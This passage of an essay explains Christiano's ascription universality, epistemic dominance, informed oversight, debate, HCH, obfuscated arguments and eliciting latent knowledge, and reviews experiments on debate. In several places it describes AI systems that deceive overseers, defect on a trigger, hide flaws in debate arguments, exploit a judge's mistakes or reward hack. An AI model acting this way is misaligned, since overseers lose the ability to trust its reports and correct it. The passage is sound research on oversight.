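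C may not state any beliefs, so we need an ascription, which is a procedure for inferring beliefs from a computation. Christiano gives several examples. We could find an encoding in which C takes questions, then either accept its answers or infer what beliefs would explain them. We could also treat C as pursuing a goal and infer what beliefs would make its choices sensible. For example, if a chess program is trying to win, its moves might suggest that it believes black wins a certain line of play.

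We could also look at how C's output depends on the facts. Suppose a program outputs 1 when given 113,327, which is prime, and would have output 0 if 113,327 had been composite. We would naturally say that the program knows the number is prime. If it would only *probably* have output 0, we might say it knows that the number is probably prime.

But 113,327 could not have been composite, so it's unclear what the program would have done if it were. Christiano doesn't know whether anyone can make this idea precise. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) suggests another way to decide whether someone knows the answer to a question, which is to ask whether she has a fast method for a whole family of similar questions and recognises that this question belongs to it. For example, a child may accept every statement of the form x + y = y + x without looking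 at the numbers. For the program, we could use the family "is n prime?" and check whether it outputs 0 for composite numbers, which a program that always outputs 1 would fail to do. However, Aaronson points out that the same question can be generalised in very different ways, and the program that always outputs 1 would pass if we chose a family containing only primes.

These procedures often disagree, and Christiano doesn't try to choose between them. If a program answers differently in Spanish and English, we can ascribe two sets of beliefs to it. We can read a chess program as trying to win and ascribe beliefs about chess to it, or read it as trying to play like a human and ascribe beliefs about people. We can also ascribe separate beliefs to the part of a program that arranges data in memory. A has to do better than every set of beliefs that these procedures ascribe. The procedures only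 define the concept, so nobody needs to be able to carry them out.

Christiano excludes only unreasonable procedures. His test, which he admits is informal, is that the ascription must not itself do the "hard work". Suppose someone reads the time on a kitchen clock, solves the mathematical problem with that number in a textbook, and ascribes the solution to the clock as a belief. If we allowed this, the clock would count as knowing a lot of mathematics, and A would have to be as good at mathematics as the person with the textbook to match it.

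Merely odd beliefs don't cause this problem. Christiano is willing to ascribe arbitrary fixed beliefs, such as what will please God, to a program that adds numbers. Nobody has a reason to trust such beliefs, so they don't make the program harder for A to beat. The same seems true of a fixed belief that happens to be correct. If we declare that the clock believes the right answer about P and NP, a judge who doesn't know the answer will treat this as a guess. C is hard to beat only if what it computes makes its beliefs accurate.

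### Whether behaviour shows what a system believes

One commenter on the post objected that inferring beliefs from behaviour is as hopeless as inferring preferences, which the commenter claimed to have shown to be impossible in general. Suppose a chess program gives away its queen. It may want to win and believe that the sacrifice works, want to lose and believe that it doesn't, or want to win and have calculated badly. We can choose between these explanations only by making assumptions about the program's goals and rationality, so the commenter concluded that we are prescribing beliefs to the program rather than discovering them.

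The philosopher Daniel Dennett makes such an assumption openly. He treats something as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its position, and predicts that it will act on them. Jago objects that this ascribes too many beliefs. A chess player who can think only a few moves ahead may miss a win, even though it follows from the rules and the position in front of him. Someone using Dennett's method would predict that the player always plays the winning moves.

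Dennett proposes starting from perfect rationality and revising downwards as necessary. Jago doubts that there is a good way to do this. If someone believes p, q and "if p then q", we can't tell whether she inferred q from the other two, or already believed q and inferred the conditional from it, so we can't tell how much reasoning ability to credit her with.

Christiano answers this kind of worry in his reply to another commenter, who asked whether an adding program has beliefs about the rules of addition. He considers all reasonable ways of ascribing beliefs to a system, and A has to do better than the beliefs ascribed in each of these ways. He therefore doesn't have to assume that there is any fact about what the system really believes, and nobody has to find out why the chess program gave away its queen.

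This reply deals with the ambiguity, but it makes the word "reasonable" more important. If Dennett's starting point were a reasonable ascription, any program that stored the axioms of arithmetic would believe every theorem, and A would have to be logically omniscient to match it. The hard-work test seems to exclude this case, because the assumption of perfect rationality supplies all the deductions. But many procedures do a little of the work, such as drawing one or two obvious conclusions from a program's output, and the test doesn't specify how much is allowed.

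Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, raises a different problem in *Nuances with ascription universality*. Suppose a program deceives its programmers, and some way of ascribing beliefs to its internal reasoning would reveal this. Now replace the program with a lookup table that lists the same output for every input. The table is just as deceptive, but it contains no reasoning that could reveal the deception. Hubinger's solution is to also consider the beliefs of whatever produced the table. He warns that this could be difficult for real AI systems, since researchers might be able to see everything inside a finished system without understanding the training process that produced it. Christiano agreed that the training process is what matters. In his terms, A can easily beat the table but may struggle to beat the process that made it.

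Under Hubinger's alternative definition, a system is ascription universal if, from our perspective, its stated beliefs contain as much information as any other beliefs we could ascribe to it. This is closer to a definition of honesty. A reader's question, *What is the connection between these two definitions of ascription universality?*, gives the example of a streetlight that switches on in the dark. The only belief worth ascribing to it is that it is dark or light outside, and anyone can tell which by looking at the lamp. It therefore seems to meet Hubinger's definition, but it would be useless as a supervisor. Christiano thought Hubinger's definition was probably the better approach in the long run, although a little harder to use in his own arguments.

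### Epistemic dominance

Once we have both sets of beliefs, we can write them as expectation functions, E1 for A and E2 for C, and compare them from the perspective of a judge, E. According to Christiano, E1 dominates E2 if, for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" condition Φ,

E[X | Φ(E1, E2)] = E[E1[X] | Φ(E1, E2)].

A bounded quantity is one whose values lie between fixed limits. Φ stands for information about the two belief sets, such as "E1's estimate of X is above 5 and E2's is below 3". The left side is the judge's estimate of X after learning Φ. The right side is what she then expects E1's estimate of X to be. If the two sides are always equal, she trusts E1 whatever she learns about E1 and E2. For example, if she learned that E1's estimate of X is about 10 and E2's is about 20, her own estimate would be about 10.

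Guesser and Tester show how the formula works. Let X be 1 if 3,001 is prime and 0 if it isn't. The judge knows how both men form their beliefs but hasn't done any divisions, and has credence 0.25 that 3,001 is prime.

| What the judge learns | Her credence that 3,001 is prime | Her estimate of Tester's credence | Her estimate of Guesser's credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
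| Guesser's credence is above 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| Tester's credence is above 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Tester's credence is below 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |

In the first row, she thinks there is a 38% chance that Tester's credence is 0.65 and a 62% chance that it is 0, which averages to 0.25. Her own credence equals her estimate of Tester's in every row, so Tester dominates Guesser on this question. Guesser doesn't dominate Tester, because her credence never equals 0.99. (For Tester's beliefs as a whole to dominate Guesser's, the formula would have to hold for every other quantity too.)

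Dominance requires much more than a better expected score. Suppose a third man, Checker, divides the number only by 17. His credence that it is prime is 0 if 17 divides it and 0.27 if not. The judge expects a Brier penalty of 0.18 for Checker, twice the 0.09 she expects for Tester. But Tester doesn't dominate Checker. If the judge learned that Tester's credence was 0.65 and Checker's was 0, she would know that 17 divides the number, so her credence would be 0, not 0.65.

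Tester fails here because Checker has information that Tester lacks, even though Tester has more overall. Someone who tried dividing by 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17, and had credence 0 if any of them worked and 0.69 otherwise, would dominate both Tester and Checker on this question. Nothing the judge could learn about Tester's and Checker's credences would reveal something this person had missed.

Dominance also depends on how the judge thinks of the two belief sets. Two programs might produce identical estimates, one by a long calculation and the other because a programmer typed them in. A judge who knows how the programs work but not what they output could trust only the calculated estimates. This solves the problem of the two programs that print opposite answers about P and NP. The judge learns nothing about P and NP from what they print, so A can dominate both on this question without knowing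 the answer, as long as the judge trusts A.

### Exact and approximate information

Christiano calls a condition "nice" if it is, roughly, simple to define and "open in the product topology". The second requirement is easiest to understand if we first leave it out, which lets the judge learn exact beliefs. The consequences below follow from the formula, but Christiano doesn't draw them in his post.

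Suppose that the judge learns that E1 is exactly some expectation function e. She then knows that E1's estimate of X is e[X], so the formula becomes

E[X | E1 = e] = e[X].

This is Reflection. Now suppose that she also learns that E2 is exactly f. She still knows that E1's estimate is e[X], so

E[X | E1 = e, E2 = f] = e[X] = E[X | E1 = e].

Once the judge knows E1, learning E2 doesn't change her estimate of any quantity, so E2 is redundant. If E1 and E2 have only finitely many possible values, the reverse is also true, because any other condition amounts to a list of possible pairs, and the judge's estimate is a weighted average over those pairs. If she agrees with E1 for every pair, she agrees with it on average. With exact information, then, dominance is Reflection plus the redundancy of E2.

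This version of dominance has the same problem with modest experts as Reflection. Let X be 1 if E1 is exactly e, and 0 otherwise. A judge who learns that E1 is e estimates X at 1, so e must also estimate it at 1. This means E1 must be certain what its own beliefs are. In the example where Ruth is 90% sure that she is the expert and Omar is 80% sure that he is, a judge with equal credence in both can totally trust the expert. But if she learns that the expert has Ruth's beliefs, she becomes certain that the expert is Ruth, while Ruth is only 90% sure. The expert's beliefs therefore don't dominate anyone's, even those of a person who knows nothing about the matter.

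Christiano's restriction to open conditions gives the judge only approximate information. We can think of E1 and E2 as infinite tables of numbers, with an entry for every quantity. A condition is open if, whenever it is true, a finite number of entries are enough to guarantee it, even if we know each only to within some margin of error. For example, "E1's credence in rain is strictly between 0.69 and 0.71" is open. "E1's credence in rain is exactly 0.7" is not open, because any margin of error would allow values other than 0.7. "E1 and E2 never differ by more than 0.1" isn't open either, because it would take infinitely many entries to guarantee it.

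He introduces the restriction to avoid paradoxes about quantities that depend on E1 itself. Suppose X is 1 if E1's estimate of X is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Learning the exact estimate would tell the judge the value of X, so she could never adopt the estimate.

Openness alone doesn't prevent this, because "E1's estimate of X is below 0.5" is an open condition, and a judge who learned it would still estimate X at 1. Christiano also describes continuity, which is stronger than openness, as the minimum plausible requirement for avoiding the paradox. A continuous condition can't jump from false to true as the beliefs change gradually, so it has to become true by degrees, like the blurred threshold in the theorem about logical induction. With blurred conditions, E1's estimate could be so close to 0.5 that the judge couldn't tell which side it was on, and she could estimate X at about 0.5 herself.

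Approximate information helps a modest expert only if the other possible experts have nearly the same opinions. The condition "the expert's credence that Ruth is the expert is above 0.5" is open, and Ruth's credence of 0.9 meets it, while Omar's of 0.2 doesn't. A judge who learned that this condition held would again be certain that the expert was Ruth. Blurring the threshold wouldn't help unless the blur covered both credences.

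The formula can also fail for ordinary subjects such as the weather. When Alice forecasts a 75% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. Someone who learned that her forecast was between 74% and 76% would have credence 0.70 in rain, not 0.75, even though they trust her about rain at every threshold. One possible repair is to drop the equation and require only that the judge still satisfy Total Trust towards E1 after learning anything about E2. This would allow both Alice and the modest expert to dominate someone who knows nothing relevant, but Tester still wouldn't dominate Checker.

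Modesty may also be less of a problem for question-answering systems than for people. If we ask such a system how it would answer another question, it can often work out the answer and report it. Christiano writes that he isn't sure his formula is exactly the right property.

### What E1 has to know

Under the formula, E1 also has to know every fact that the judge knows. Suppose she tosses a coin, sees that it landed heads, and tells nobody. Let X be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Her estimate is 1 and E1's is 0.5, so the formula fails before she learns anything about E1 or E2. Christiano accepts this consequence. A debate that he judges himself might be universal from his perspective, but a debate with another judge couldn't be unless he believed that the other judge knew everything he knows.

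A commenter used a similar example, a random number that only the judge knows, and suggested a weaker condition:

E[X | E1[X]] = E[X | E1[X], Φ(E1, E2)].

Here the judge learns E1's estimate of X and combines it with everything else she knows, but she doesn't have to adopt it. After that, no further information about E1 and E2 may change her own estimate. The coin no longer causes a problem, because her estimate is 1 on both sides.

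Christiano replied that E1 would still have to know what the judge knows. He imagined a bit Y (a 0 or a 1) that only the judge knows, and two hard-to-estimate quantities, Z[0] and Z[1], that E1 and E2 know but the judge doesn't. He let X = Z[Y], so Y determines whether X is Z[0] or Z[1].

For example, suppose there are two envelopes, numbered 0 and 1, and each contains either $0 or $100. The judge thinks that the four possible combinations are equally likely. E1 and E2 have looked inside both envelopes. The judge has secretly chosen envelope 1 by tossing a coin, and X is the amount in the chosen envelope. E1 thinks that each envelope is equally likely to be the chosen one, so its estimate of X is the average of the two amounts.

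| Envelope 0 | Envelope 1 (chosen) | E1's estimate of X | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $0 | $100 | $50 | $100 |
| $100 | $0 | $50 | $0 |
| $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |

If the judge learns that E1's estimate of X is $50, the two middle rows remain, and her own estimate of X is also $50. If she also learns that E1's estimate of the amount in envelope 1 is above $90, only the second row remains, and her estimate of X rises to $100. The weaker condition doesn't allow this change, so it fails, even though E1 knows as much about the envelopes as E2 does. It fails only because E1 doesn't know about the coin.

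The judge could avoid the problem by using a different number, E1's estimate of X *given that the coin chose envelope 1*. That is $100 in the second row and $0 in the third. New Reflection makes the same kind of adjustment when the judge has learned something that the expert hasn't. This is easy for one coin toss, but in general she would have to condition on every relevant fact she knows, and people can't list everything they know. Christiano agreed that a definition that relaxed the requirement would be nice, but he didn't have one.

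### The family A[C]

No single A can dominate every computation, because some computations are more sophisticated than A. Christiano therefore defines universality for a family of question-answering systems, one system A[C] for each computation C. A[C] epistemically dominates C if the beliefs A[C] states dominate the beliefs any reasonable procedure ascribes to C. The family is ascription universal if A[C] epistemically dominates C for every C. Both definitions depend on the judge's perspective and on the language in which A[C] answers.

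He wants A[C] to need only slightly more computing power than C. He compares this to a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program with only a modest slowdown. In the idealised version of the definition, A[C] depends only on how complex C is, and we may assume that A[C] finds the best possible arguments or answers.

One candidate for A[C] is a debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information, and each system tries to win. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The human doesn't have to follow the whole argument, because the opponents concentrate on the part they disagree about.

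One example is counting primes. Twelve of the 50 odd numbers from 3,001 to 3,099 are prime. Suppose one system claims there are 13. It then has to state how many are among the first 25 numbers and how many are among the last 25. If the two counts add up to 13, at least one is wrong, and the other system points out a wrong one. The first system then has to split that half in the same way, and so on. After at most six splits, the systems disagree about a single number, and the human can test whether it is prime. She does a few additions and one test instead of 50 tests.

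Irving and colleagues also consider replacing the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which means that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If the number of statements may also grow polynomially, a debate between perfect players can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. They call such results only analogies, since real AI systems won't be perfect players. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to check only a small part of the transcript, and that the size of this part grows with the logarithm of the problem's size.

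A dishonest system might break a false claim into so many parts that its opponent can't find the false one. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the opponent only has to give a probability for each part, not find the false one, and the first system chooses which part to debate further.

Christiano hopes that a debate with n rounds would dominate any beliefs we could ascribe to a fast computation with n − 1 rounds of alternation. A round of alternation is a step from "there is a statement" to "for every reply", or back. For example, a player has a winning first move in a game if *there is* a move such that, *for every* reply, the player can still win.

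Another candidate is HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"). In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first published in 2016), Christiano imagines a man called Hugh with a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. The copies need not pass a question on forever, because a copy can answer easy questions himself and divide hard ones into parts. For example, he might see that a theorem follows from three smaller results and ask a different copy to prove each one.

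A commenter asked about a tree of people ten levels deep, where each person thinks for a day and can ask the next level ten questions. The tree contains over a billion days of thinking, or about three million years. Christiano guessed that it could start without calculus and reach something like general relativity, though he said this was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic.

The same commenter pointed out that the definition may have several solutions. A strange one is a "universal answer" that persuades any Hugh who reads it to give the same answer, so every copy gives it because the next copy did. Christiano agreed that this can happen if the chain of questions never ends, and that ruling out the bad solutions takes separate work. He also describes a variant called max-HCH, in which the machine searches for the answer that Hugh would rate most highly after consulting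 the machine, instead of imitating Hugh.

Real systems can't search perfectly for the best arguments or answers, so Christiano also gives a practical version of the definition, in which A[C] can use C itself as a hint. If C is the training of a neural network, A[C] might be a debate between systems that can see the network's internal values throughout training. HCH could use tools for interpreting the network and look up the examples it learned from.

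## Which systems could be ascription universal, and what would follow

Suppose a company trains an AI system to write stories, and an overseer scores each one. One story copies a chapter from an obscure book. The overseer can't search every book, so it may give the copied chapter a high score and so train the system to copy. Christiano calls the problem of giving an overseer enough information to judge a system's work "informed oversight". An ascription universal overseer would solve it here. If some reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to the system includes the belief that the chapter is copied, the overseer's score has to take that into account.

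### The argument for informed oversight

Let U(a) be how good action *a* really is. A judge with her own beliefs wants to know whether the system will choose good actions if the overseer trains it. Christiano's argument has five steps.

1. The overseer rewards each action with its own best estimate of U.
2. The system takes the action with the highest reward.
3. So if the system chooses *a* over *b*, the overseer's estimate of U(a) − U(b) is above 0 (ignoring ties).
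4. From the judge's perspective, the overseer's beliefs dominate the system's, so her own estimates match what she expects the overseer's to be.
5. Her estimate of U(a) − U(b) is therefore above 0 too, so she expects *a* to be better than *b*.

Suppose the system's own story is worth 6 and the copied chapter is worth 0, but an ignorant overseer would give the chapter 8. The system submits the chapter. A judge who learned that the system believed the chapter was copied would value it at 0 while the overseer still valued it at 8, so step 4 fails. A universal overseer would give the chapter 0, so the system would submit its own story.

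Step 2 assumes that the system keeps choosing what the overseer would reward after its training ends, when it may face new situations. A system could learn to behave well until it is told that someone has factored RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes, and it would still score perfectly in training. Universality doesn't rule this out, because the system may have no belief about what it will do later. Christiano suggests training another system to search for situations in which the first one would misbehave. The searcher could describe a situation, such as "someone has factored the number", without having to find the factors.

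Step 5 is a conclusion about what the judge expects, and she may be wrong. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano argues that a conclusion about her expectations is enough. Suppose C designs a computer with a hidden backdoor. If C has good reason to think the backdoor will work, A[C] knows about it. C might still succeed by luck, if it relied on an assumption that A[C] considered silly but that turned out to be true. Someone who tried a great many computations could find a lucky one, and in that case Christiano would apply universality to the whole search. He reasons that people worry about AI because they expect something bad to happen, so removing the grounds for this expectation deals with the problem, even though it doesn't guarantee a good outcome.

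That defence is weaker if the judge trusts the overseer for bad reasons. A debate between extremely persuasive systems might convince her with an invalid argument. If nothing she could learn about the two sets of beliefs would then change her mind, the debate would still satisfy the definition. Christiano doesn't think debate or HCH would be universal if the people in them could receive arbitrary inputs, since complicated inputs might make them behave badly. He would restrict them to inputs they can handle sensibly, and expects even this to need further safeguards.

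### Programs that are hard to match

Christiano looks at four kinds of program whose beliefs might be hard for A to match. In three of them, C searches through many programs until it finds one, f, that correctly predicts the answers to a set of past questions. It then uses f to answer new ones, which is roughly how machine learning works. This good record gives the judge a reason to trust what f computes, so A can't dismiss it as a guess.

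If f has a good record, A can use f for that reason too, so the record alone doesn't create much work for A. Fitting a straight line to some points, for example, probably doesn't involve any knowledge that the person fitting it lacks. A has to do more when f's calculations imply other facts that nobody can check against the past data.

The easiest case is a program that deduces conclusions from axioms, such as the rules of poker and "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". HCH can follow the same deductions and calculate how well the axioms predict the past data. Suppose that Bob's eyes twitched in 40 past hands and that he was bluffing in 32 of them. Suppose also that HCH starts with credence 0.01 that a twitch means an 80% chance of a bluff, and credence 0.99 that a twitch is uninformative and the chance is 50%. The data are about 2,230 times as probable under the first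 hypothesis, so HCH's credence in it rises to 0.96. HCH can then draw the program's other conclusions, including whether Bob was bluffing in hands where he never showed his cards.

The past data fit "the axioms are true" and "the axioms give the right answers when people can check" equally well. The ratio between their probabilities therefore never changes, and HCH must have thought the simpler claim more probable to begin with. A mistake about this would often do little harm, but it becomes dangerous if f is pursuing a goal of its own and gives true answers only to earn trust that it can exploit later.

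Another kind of program simulates physics. It sets up a physical situation, calculates what happens next, and reads the answer off the result. HCH can again use the past data to confirm that the simulation is accurate, but it may not know what the simulation is about. Suppose f simulates every atom in a room that contains Alice and Bob. If we can ascribe beliefs about Alice and Bob to f, then HCH has to extract these beliefs from a list of atoms.

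Christiano proposes searching for a "bridging" hypothesis, which links the atoms to people. For example, HCH might guess that a certain cluster of atoms is Bob. If the cluster moves to the door whenever Bob is known to have left, the guess becomes more probable. Christiano hopes that finding such a link isn't much harder than finding the simulation, because the simulation was selected for its answers to questions about people. He doesn't prove this, and he also assumes that some reasonable procedure ascribes beliefs about Alice and Bob to a calculation about atoms.

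### An alien method

Christiano worries more about a program that predicts well by a method no person would use. His example is a program that forecasts whether the stock market will rise today. It takes a long list of statements and fills in a square table, or matrix, with one number for each pair. Each number is meant to represent the credence that both statements in the pair are true, or, when a statement is paired with itself, the credence in that statement.

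The numbers must be consistent with the known logical connections between the statements. The matrix must also be positive semidefinite. On the intended reading, this means that if we count each true statement as 1 and each false one as 0, the estimated square of any weighted sum of the statements is never negative. The program chooses the matrix with the largest determinant that meets these conditions, then outputs the credence that the market will rise.

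A small version shows why this could give sensible answers. Suppose there are only three statements, and one is already known to be true. Let p be the credence that the market will rise and q the credence that it will rise by more than 1%.

| | Known truth | Rises | Rises by more than 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Known truth** | 1 | p | q |
| **Rises** | p | p | q |
| **Rises by more than 1%** | q | q | q |

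The determinant of this matrix is (1 − p) × (p − q) × q. These factors are the credences in no rise, a small rise and a large rise. They add up to 1, so their product is largest when each is 1/3, and the program outputs 2/3. Someone who knew nothing about the market and treated the three cases alike would also answer 2/3.

With hundreds of statements, nobody could check the result like this. There may still be an argument that the method works, but Christiano doesn't want A to depend on finding it. Finding the argument could be harder than finding f, and a version people could understand might be much longer than f. He also doubts that every good method has such an explanation. A would therefore have to work out from f's success alone that the other numbers in the matrix are credences worth trusting.

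Bayesian reasoning might manage this by preferring simpler explanations. HCH could accept separately that the conditions on the matrix match known facts under the intended reading and that f happens to predict well. Or it could accept the single claim that the real world tends to fit matrices with large determinants under that reading, which would explain both. If the two separate claims were independent and each had a prior probability of one in a million, the prior probability of both being true would be one in a trillion. A single claim with a prior of one in a billion would be a thousand times more probable.

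The speculative part is whether the single claim is simpler. Christiano hopes it is simpler in exactly those cases where a person would, on reflection, trust the matrix. He admits he has no formal version of Bayesian reasoning that applies here. The standard version assumes logical omniscience, while HCH has to work out what each hypothesis implies as it goes.

### Programs that design programs

People also trust some programs that don't have much of a track record. Someone who writes a program that searches for proofs and accepts only those that pass a proof checker trusts the results because she understands the design. Similarly, a computation might contain a program f that derives a new program g by reasoning and starts using g with little testing.

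The judge trusts g because she trusts f, and f's reasoning supports g. If A dominates f, A also knows why g should work. Matching g is then the original problem with a starting point that includes everything f knows. Christiano is cautiously optimistic about this case, as long as A's method doesn't depend on the details of the judge's original beliefs. He is much more worried about programs that work for no reason anyone can find.

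One of his candidates for A uses HCH both to rate how informative a piece of advice is for answering a given question and to answer the question using that advice. A[C] is the answer HCH gives with the highest-rated advice of about the same length as the description of C. Max-HCH is the variant that searches for highly rated answers, and he hopes that multiplying its budget by some constant is enough to dominate max-HCH with the original budget.

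These candidates rely on a perfect search. Christiano thought that none of the practical versions he listed was likely to be universal without additional ideas. The practical versions would also have to cover C's training, because the informed oversight argument would fail if the overseer dominated only something like Hubinger's lookup table, whose entries come from earlier reasoning. *Nuances with ascription universality* suggests that a powerful system could produce such a table by training a smaller system to imitate it.

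### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020, Beth Barnes described a problem with debates in which one system splits its claim into parts and the other picks a part to challenge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives an example in which x is the product of two very large primes and a dishonest debater claims that x is prime. The debater divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. The opponent has to choose a range where the claim is false.

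Both debaters can run a fast test, Miller–Rabin, which shows that x isn't prime but doesn't reveal a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to find one. If one claim in ten is false at every stage, an opponent who guesses for ten rounds has one chance in ten billion of ending up at the mistake. The dishonest debater therefore almost always wins, even though both debaters know that it is wrong. This is a serious problem for universality, because a judge who knew the test's result would believe the test and not the debate. A debate under these rules therefore doesn't dominate even a simple computation.

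In prover-estimator debate, the opponent can give each of the ten claims a 0.9 probability of being true. The first debater then has to pick a claim and say whether 0.9 is too high or too low. It can't find the factor either, so it will probably pick a true claim, for which 0.9 is off by only 0.1. If it splits that claim into ten in the same way, the opponent's error falls to about 0.01. The first debater's reward is proportional to the error, so it gains little from hiding the mistake.

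An honest debater must be able to win too, which requires what *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* calls a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. The majority disappears only if at least 10 of the 40 are wrong, and that is certain only if the 40 have, on average, at least a 1/4 chance of being wrong. So ρ is 4. In a proof with 1,000 steps, any single mistake ruins the conclusion, so ρ is 1,000. An opponent could give each step only a 0.1% chance of being wrong and still reject the whole proof.

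The protocol therefore rejects true claims for which the honest debater knows only unstable arguments. It can't tell these apart from false claims whose mistakes are well hidden. The paper suggests that debaters might give machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use the new protocol for the rest.

The main theorem assumes that the honest debater can correctly answer every subquestion in its argument. If the debate has d levels below the original question, such a debater with a stable argument can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). Against a suitable opponent, a debater who is right only a fraction c of the time can expect at most c/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error. Trainers could therefore tell from the average payoff whether training had worked. The difference may be small, since with ρ = 4 and d = 3 the honest debater's guaranteed expected payoff is only 1/256. The opponent needs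 more computing power than the first debater, and the bound on how much more includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each split. This factor is about a billion for ten parts.

A July 2026 revision also corrected the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly. The corrected result is still the best answer so far to obfuscated arguments, but it is narrower than universality. It shows that systems have an incentive to answer correctly on average when they know all the supporting facts, but not that the debate captures everything one could ascribe to them.

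### Getting a system to report what it knows

In 2021, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed a related problem, eliciting latent knowledge. The task is to train a capable AI system to report its beliefs honestly, regardless of how training has shaped its internal workings. A universal overseer, by contrast, would have to work out what the system knows.

Suppose an engineer trains a system to classify computer code as correct or incorrect. She checks its answers on code she understands, and never makes a mistake. The system might learn to report whether the code works, or to predict what the engineer would say. Both policies earn the same rewards in training, but they give different answers later, when the system is given code with a bug too subtle for her to find.

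*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that this problem is general. If the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong elsewhere, a training method that accepts any system with the best possible behaviour in training may produce one that predicts the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every system that performs perfectly by the evaluator's standard predicts the evaluator.

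The theorem shows that a bad result is possible with a perfect evaluator, but it doesn't give the probability. It also doesn't rule out methods that look inside the system or otherwise favour honest systems. Friedl and colleagues assume that the people and the system describe the world with the same variables, which removes the problem of finding Alice and Bob among the atoms. They also assume that every agent makes the best possible use of its model of the world, so their result covers facts that the evaluator can't observe, but not a system that knows more only because it has calculated further.

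The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, is trying to estimate how a neural network will behave from the numbers that make up the network, without running it on sample inputs. It also wants tools that detect new structure as training adds it and use this to improve the estimates. That would address Hubinger's point about the training process, but ARC says it still needs to develop these methods. Other researchers test simpler methods. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, studied language models in settings where the models state things they believe to be false. The methods that worked best were further training on general examples that discourage deception, and prompts that encourage honesty.

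### Judges who make mistakes

Most theorems about debate assume that the human judge answers her small part of the question correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that formal work often goes further and treats human judgments as correct by definition. Its own guarantees are for a person checking a single model, and they depend instead on how often a check would pass a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly.

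A judge's occasional mistakes may do a lot of damage in training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models debaters who have to learn what the judge accepts. They see her verdict on each debate but never the true answer. For every constant d greater than 1, there are problems on which the best deterministic learner makes at most d mistakes if the judge is always right. If she misjudges k debates, every learner makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to d × k on those same problems. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels, the error rate can eventually fall to about the rate of wrong labels, but here it may never fall that far. The paper also constructs problems that competing debaters can't learn at all but cooperating ones can learn after a few mistakes. These are worst cases, so they don't show how often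 real training would go wrong.

Experiments show that debate can help a weaker judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), human judges chose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the judges started with a false belief. After they read a debate between two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for one answer, accuracy didn't improve.

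An accuracy of 57.6% is still not far above guessing. Some AI judges that were supposed to be weaker than the debaters got about 85% right before seeing any debate, so the human judges probably learned far less than the debaters knew. The AI judges gained less consistently from debate. GPT-5.2 went from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance. In panels of similar AI judges, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones.

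Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for what makes the difference. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In some runs the stronger model only defended its solution, and in others a critic based on the same model could also agree or disagree. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

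| Stronger model and judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain from the critic, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 |

The last two differences could easily be due to chance. In those pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's assessment without checking it. In the other three pairs, the critic was better than the judge, and the judge checked the critic's assessment. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation for the different results as a hypothesis because there were only five pairs. Letting the models reply to each other made no measurable difference, so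 nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement.

These experiments used models that had not been trained to win debates. Carro and colleagues also describe two training studies from 2026. Kenton and colleagues found that training with debate led to less reward hacking than standard training on AI feedback. Reward hacking is when a system earns high scores without doing the task properly. Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker AI judge, which improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

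## What makes a reference perspective acceptable

Expected scores, Total Trust and epistemic dominance all compare beliefs from a judge's perspective, so people who don't share her beliefs need a reason to use her perspective. Philosophers have proposed several perspectives for this role and several conditions a good one should meet.

### Five candidates

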